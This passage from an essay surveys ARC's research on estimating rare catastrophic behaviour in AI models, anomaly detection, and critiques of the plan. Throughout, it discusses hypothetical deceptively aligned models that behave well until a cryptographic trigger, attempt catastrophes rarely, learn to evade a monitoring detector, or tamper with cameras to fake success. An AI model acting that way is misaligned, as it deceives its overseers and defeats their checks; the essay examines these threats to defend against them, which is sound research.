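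But if a single cause, the genuine factorisation, makes all the checks pass together, the chance is $10^{-3}$. The estimate is then too low by a factor of a trillion, and every extra check makes it another thousand times too low. An explanation that includes the common cause would correct this, just as recognising that two factors were the same quantity corrected the estimate of $X^2$. The commenter expected this pattern to be fairly common, since networks often infer one hidden fact from many pieces of evidence.

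Estimates can also be too high. A model might invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never give real ones. If the estimator can't distinguish the two, it will count catastrophes that never happen.

The commenter doubted that a purely algorithmic method could come to understand the inputs this well, though training is itself an algorithm that does. Xu agreed that it was "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". He said ARC had other hopes too, such as learning some things from experiments and adding an "algorithmic cherry on top" to produce the estimate.

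This approach assumes a usable detector. In ARC's post, Xu's default detector is a weaker AI that the developers trust. It gets more time than the assistant, can question the assistant about each part of a plan, and can run its own experiments. Another commenter pointed out that if the detector isn't robust, training against the estimate could teach the assistant to evade the detector. Xu accepted this but thought that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough. If a deceptive assistant attempts a catastrophe on a billionth of its tests and the detector catches a millionth of those attempts, the probability of a detected attempt on any given test is $10^{-15}$. A good enough estimator could still distinguish this from an honest assistant's rate.

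The argument fails if the assistant knows of catastrophes that the detector can never recognise. It also fails if honest assistants set off false alarms more often than deceptive ones slip up. Xu planned to strengthen the detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that the assistant chose because it looks harmless. Low probability estimation would then depend on mechanistic anomaly detection, which has its own problem with false alarms that ARC hasn't solved.

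The same commenter wondered whether the developers could have the weaker AI monitor the assistant after release. Xu answered that monitoring doesn't produce a model that is itself unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that in some situations there may be no safe action to fall back on when the monitor flags a problem.

### A test on small language models

Xu admitted in his post that ARC's estimates had not beaten methods that search for bad inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) gave the details a month later in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested both approaches on three language models, with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters and English words in no sensible order. Each method had to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next.

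The researchers found the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind. They chose 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss the token whose frequency was being estimated.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They drew texts from an altered source $q$ in which the token comes up more often, then corrected for the change by weighting each hit by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original source. If a hit is 1,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$, it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

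ARC's own approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need any hits. The better version splits the model's final activations into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any text with the second part from any other, so $n$ real samples yield $n^2$ artificial ones, or more than 4 billion from 65,000 samples.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than this. The remaining method, which fits a bell curve, was barely better than always guessing the same number.

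ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives two reasons for still preferring extrapolation. First, if a model computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling would return 0. Treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of that code's probability, $2^{-256}$. Second, developers lower an importance-sampling estimate by training on the bad inputs it finds, which is essentially adversarial training again. They could lower an extrapolated estimate without having any bad inputs.

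This is a good reason to keep working on extrapolation, but the experiment didn't show that extrapolation works when search is hopeless, because it included no such case. The setup was also very different from the engineering assistant. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently and looked only at single-token outputs, which a developer could block with a filter.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and tokens. They objected that the 2024 scoring had used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, to adjust each method's estimates. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens, while ARC's method gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu attributed the overestimates mainly to the presumption of independence, since two parts can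 be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

Their own method also works on activations, but it approaches the rare event in stages. At each stage it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, discards the others, makes varied copies of those it kept, and sets a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of seven stages, the estimate is $10^{-7}$. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with ARC's on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, ARC's method did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the preferable error in a safety audit. The new method still relies on a simplified distribution of activations, and it may count activations that no actual text could produce.

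For full-size chat models, practical progress so far has come from sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives a harmful answer when the same request is repeated many times. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random responses. Angell and colleagues then estimated such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs, by altering the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampling from that version and reweighting the results. This is useful for estimating the risk of ordinary misuse, but it works only if the unsafe version produces the harmful answers, and it wouldn't reveal a model that behaves harmfully only on an input nobody can supply.

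ARC's best result on rare events is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports errors below 30% for events 100 times rarer than sampling could handle with similar compute.

### Triggers that no test can contain

Matolcsi, one of the seven colleagues Xu credited, later criticized this plan too. In his *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), he asked which inputs the probability should cover. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or about one in 125 billion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and the model may not contain information about that real-world correlation.

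ARC held that its estimator needs only the information the model has. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it ruled out most everyday uses. A model usually lacks the information to predict how often users will provoke it into odd behaviour, so an estimator limited to the same information can't predict this either.

He was more hopeful about using the estimate only as a number to reduce in training, at least with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. An attacker would propose distributions of inputs instead of single inputs, and developers would train the model to lower its estimated risk on each distribution. But he expected it to be very hard to describe a distribution of only realistic inputs and to guess that the model might misbehave on some of them.

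The RSA-2048 trigger shows how far this could fall short. If a test prompt contained a random 1,024-bit number, the chance that it was one of the two factors would be around $10^{-308}$. Even a perfect estimator would then give a risk so low that the training signal would be lost in the noise. The model would still have its plan when someone published the factors. Matolcsi noted that MAD doesn't have this problem, because it examines each input as it arrives.

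His biggest worry was that LPE might not work at all. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random words and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". There are so many unlikely routes to that ending that he couldn't see how anyone would estimate their total probability. This objection to Xu's plan is weaker than it looks, because an honest model could easily end a story that way. Xu wanted to detect catastrophes so complicated that a model reaches them only on purpose, and a rough estimate might be enough for those.

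Matolcsi's question about what it means to know as much as the model does is harder to answer. It might mean knowing whatever training "knew" when it shaped the network, but after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what that meant for the ChatGPT example. Or it might mean knowing the probability that a scheming model itself assigns to seeing its signal. In that case, he argued, ARC has to solve ELK again, because it must extract a belief that the model is hiding.

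Xu had partly anticipated this in his 2024 post. He conceded that a deceptive model might use a cryptographic puzzle as its signal and that the methods he described would miss it. He hoped to deal with such cases by understanding the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, which he called very closely related to ELK. Matolcsi didn't see how LPE would help with that. The belief in question is present in the model when it makes its plan, while LPE studies how activations vary over many other inputs.

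## Whether the explanations can be found

Detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of rare catastrophes both start from a heuristic explanation of the model. Xu thought the hardest part would be making these explanations "findable". He pointed out to Filan that ARC could define them as proofs, but a proof about a neural network might amount to running the whole computation. He thought it unlikely that ARC would find explanations and then have no use for them.

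Xu thought the most likely outcome was that the research would produce nothing. He gave a 1 in 7 chance that everything would work roughly as planned within about five years. He had been quoting that estimate for some months, so he shortened the period to about four and a half years, which ends around the start of 2028.

The first quarter of 2023 had been "a bit rough", but Xu reported some progress since then. ARC had written down exactly what a good estimator should do for one simple class of circuits, whose gates only square numbers. It had also found a method of tracking correlations that was more accurate on most of the circuits it tried, and it had a clearer idea of which cases would be hard for anomaly detection. Xu rated all this as "par", meaning enough to make the work worth doing. In 2024 he urged many alignment researchers to consider moving to AI control, which aims to make AI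 systems safe to use even if they are misaligned, but he still spent most of his own time on ARC's agenda.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC expects explanations to exist because of what it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a computation does something that seems very unlikely based on a simple guess, there is a reason for it, and in the right formal language the reason is not much longer than a statement of the surprising fact.

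For example, a reversible circuit on three bits shuffles the eight possible inputs. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to shuffle them, and only one leaves every input where it was. The chance that a random shuffle does this falls rapidly as bits are added. If a large, complicated-looking circuit leaves every input unchanged, ARC expects to find a reason, such as the second half undoing the first.

ARC has looked for counterexamples. The closest one Xu described to Filan comes from Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both around some size $M$. There are about $M^2$ such pairs, and a number around $M^n$ has a chance of roughly $1/M^{n-1}$ of being an $n$th power. If nothing else relates these numbers, the expected number of solutions of that size is about

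$$M^2\cdot\frac{1}{M^{n-1}} = M^{3-n}.$$

For $n=4$ this is $1/M$, which shrinks so fast that the guess is few solutions or none. For $n=3$ it doesn't shrink, so every doubling of $M$ should add about as many solutions as the last. The guess is then infinitely many solutions, but there are none. Xu said the argument that corrects this guess is basically the proof itself, which is long.

Xu thought the principle might still survive. The guess predicts so few solutions that someone would have to check very many numbers before it became surprising to find none, and by then the surprising fact would be big enough to allow for a long explanation. He found it unclear whether this example supported the principle or counted against it.

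The principle also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation. Even if a short explanation exists for everything a model does, finding it could take far longer than training the model did.

### "Obama" and good behaviour

Matolcsi found the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. In a 2025 sequence of posts on the obstacles facing ARC, he explained that he was more worried about the search for explanations. At the time, ARC planned to build the explanation while the model trained. An automatic process would improve the explanation step by step, guided by a score for its quality, until the computing time ran out.

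Matolcsi's example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 election and everything that led up to it, but inside the network the pairing is an empirical regularity, a fact learned from the data that has no further explanation there.

The search needs to explain "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to", even though this can look like the same kind of fact because it was true throughout training. If the search accepts it without explanation, ARC will miss a deceptively aligned model. For such a model, the search has to break the statement down into something like "the model wants power" and "behaving nicely for now is a good way to get it". ARC therefore needs a score that lets the search leave "Obama" unexplained but makes it keep looking for an explanation of good behaviour, and Matolcsi didn't see how to write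 one.

Rewarding the search based on how much it explains wouldn't work. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. By most standards an explanation that connects the two facts is better, so the search might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. Explaining only the model's reasoning, and not its picture of the world, wouldn't help either. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate the two, and a model's reasoning may have quirks that nothing it has learned explains, just as human psychology has quirks that people can't explain.

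ARC had considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. The search would then need to find only an explanation of why the detector so rarely finds a catastrophe, and this might lead to the parts of the model where deception could be hidden. Matolcsi reported that ARC had no actual plan for tracing the detector's output back to those parts.

He saw a related problem with explanations that refer to goals. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. Explanations will need shortcuts like this in a world full of people and AI systems. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera images equally well whether the AI guarded the diamond or hacked the cameras, much as Filan had worried. Matolcsi didn't know which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

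He said people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was much lower, though he thought the work had a decent chance of producing some useful technique along the way.

### Copying the choices that training makes

A commenter who defended ARC's plan pointed out that training already solves a problem like this. A network has a limited number of parameters, so it can't store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately. It has to learn a general rule for these, but it also has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Nobody specifies which facts to generalise and which to memorise. Training just reduces the error, and the network ends up with a sensible division between the two.

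A search for explanations that ran in parallel with training might make the same choices about what to take as given. It would take "Obama" as given because the model does, but not a deceptive model's good behaviour, because such a model derives that behaviour by reasoning. For low probability estimation, Xu similarly hoped to do only the work that training had to do.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. He wasn't very surprised that training divides up a network's capacity well, since training roughly favours simple models that fit the data. But this preference doesn't rule out scheming. ARC's search would have to reliably find explanations of scheming, even though these would improve neither the model's performance nor the simplicity of the account. It would also have to ignore other things that are equally irrelevant to performance.

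This rejoinder is strong if the search scores explanations only on how well they account for the model's outputs. The short explanation "the model behaves well" fits a clean training record perfectly, and adding the hidden plan wouldn't improve the fit. The commenter's reply works better if explanations must also account for the steps inside the network. Training built the parts of the network that do the planning, so an explanation that left them out would be incomplete.

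Jacob Hilton, who was then leading ARC's research, at first hoped to postpone the problem. He thought the best case for ARC's work was a formal framework that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks, whatever they used it for. After further discussion, he accepted that no realistic use in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still thought the regularities would be easier to deal with once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

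### What ARC now leaves unexplained

In 2025 ARC still expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This made it hard to answer Matolcsi's question of why the model's honesty should need an explanation if the queen's value doesn't.

By 2026 ARC had changed its position and intended to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, the value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the way the players choose their moves. ARC thinks it should be possible to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a particular chess program's chances, and to get a more accurate answer than an estimate from playing many games.

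Only facts about data remain unexplained. For example, nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so someone has to measure it. In ARC's 2026 overview of its research, Michael Winer argues that relying on measurement here is safe because training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world that way. The exception is data someone has deliberately poisoned.

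To treat "the model always behaves nicely" as a fact about the data, someone would have to suppose that the world supplies only inputs on which this particular model happens to behave nicely. ARC argues that describing such a world takes about as much information as describing the model, so a method that prefers simple facts wouldn't choose it. By contrast, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up only a tiny part of the network.

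ARC used to imagine a separate explanation for each quantity it wanted to estimate. It now wants a single body of advice about the whole model, roughly as large as the model and collected during training. An estimator would use this advice to answer typical questions, and could use more computing time to improve an answer. The advice could leave out unimportant details, which the estimator would handle with that extra computing time.

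This is a good answer to Matolcsi's objection about where to direct the effort. A plan to deceive is a computation, so a complete account of the model's learned structure would include it even if the plan never affected the model's score. But the task is now much larger, and ARC acknowledges that it has moved the difficulty to the earlier steps of its plan. ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn. It hopes to learn roughly the same facts as the model by training on a similar objective, but Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on real data.

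Anomaly detection has meanwhile become a lower priority for ARC. Winer couldn't explain how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either.

### Competing with sampling

ARC can now measure some of its progress against a target called the matching sampling principle. To meet it, estimates made from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as estimates made by running the network on sampled inputs with the same amount of compute. ARC mostly works on a version that requires this only on average, over networks with random weights.

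An estimate of this kind may never assume that the cases nobody has checked resemble the ones somebody has. Winer's example is a function that gives +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone wants its average over all the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, and checks 1,000 of them. If 520 give +1 and 480 give −1, the sampling estimate is

$$\frac{520-480}{1{,}000}=0.04.$$

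ARC's method starts by presuming that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so its default guess is 0. The 1,000 checks then count only for themselves:

$$\frac{520-480}{2^{30}}\approx 0.00000004.$$

The true average is very close to 0, so the second estimate is much better. But if the function had a pattern that nobody had pointed out, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

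Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to random networks. They extended Xu's bell-curve method with higher-order cumulants, a series of corrections for how the activations depart from a bell curve. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer), ignoring constant factors. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions.

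They also tested the method on networks 256 neurons wide that replace negative numbers with 0, a common step. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

Depth is a problem because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with $L$ hidden layers and width $n$, the squared error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $K$ is the highest order of correction they track. This bound grows as the network gets deeper or narrower.

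### The public contest

In May 2026 ARC invited the public to improve on these methods. Entrants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average output within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible programs not to use sampling. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, offered $100,000 in prizes for the final phase, including $20,000 for the entry whose ideas contributed most to ARC's research.

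The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, summarised the entrants' write-ups with help from a language model. One team cut the error of ARC's approach at the last layer by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a sampling method that spread its inputs very evenly. The same team did better by combining the two approaches, using an estimate from the weights at layer 9 to correct its samples. This reduced the final error by about 18%.

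For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to give methods like ARC's a better chance. This reduced $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, so with $K=3$ the conjectured limit on the error fell by a factor of $8^3=512$. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that used third-order cumulants and ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard with a quarter of the allowed computation. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the prizes depend on a later run on new networks.

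The Phase 1 result shows that sampling is hard to beat on deep networks even when the weights are random, and modern language models are deep. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better method may exist.

### From random networks to trained ones

None of these results tests whether anyone can find explanations. A random network has no learned structure, so ARC's estimator needs no advice about it and works from its default guesses. Those guesses fail for trained networks, where ARC admits that good estimates are hard to get "even for tiny models".

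In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, using their estimates, computed from the weights, in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggested that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network stopped being random.

ARC still plans, as Xu did, to start from the estimator for random weights and update it during training. It doesn't yet know how to record the structure that training adds. Winer's best guess is to use some kind of compressed description, and he gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely specify the finished network. But using that description would mean repeating the whole training run.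 So the advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". He thinks good toy examples would be a huge help and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found such explanations eventually. The second is that explaining something a network has learned is not much harder than finding it through training, which he thinks is less likely than not.

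Overall, Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. Xu's estimate of 1 in 7 had a different deadline, so the two figures don't show whether ARC's prospects have improved since 2023. Christiano still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. He also thinks that if ARC's bets are wrong, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
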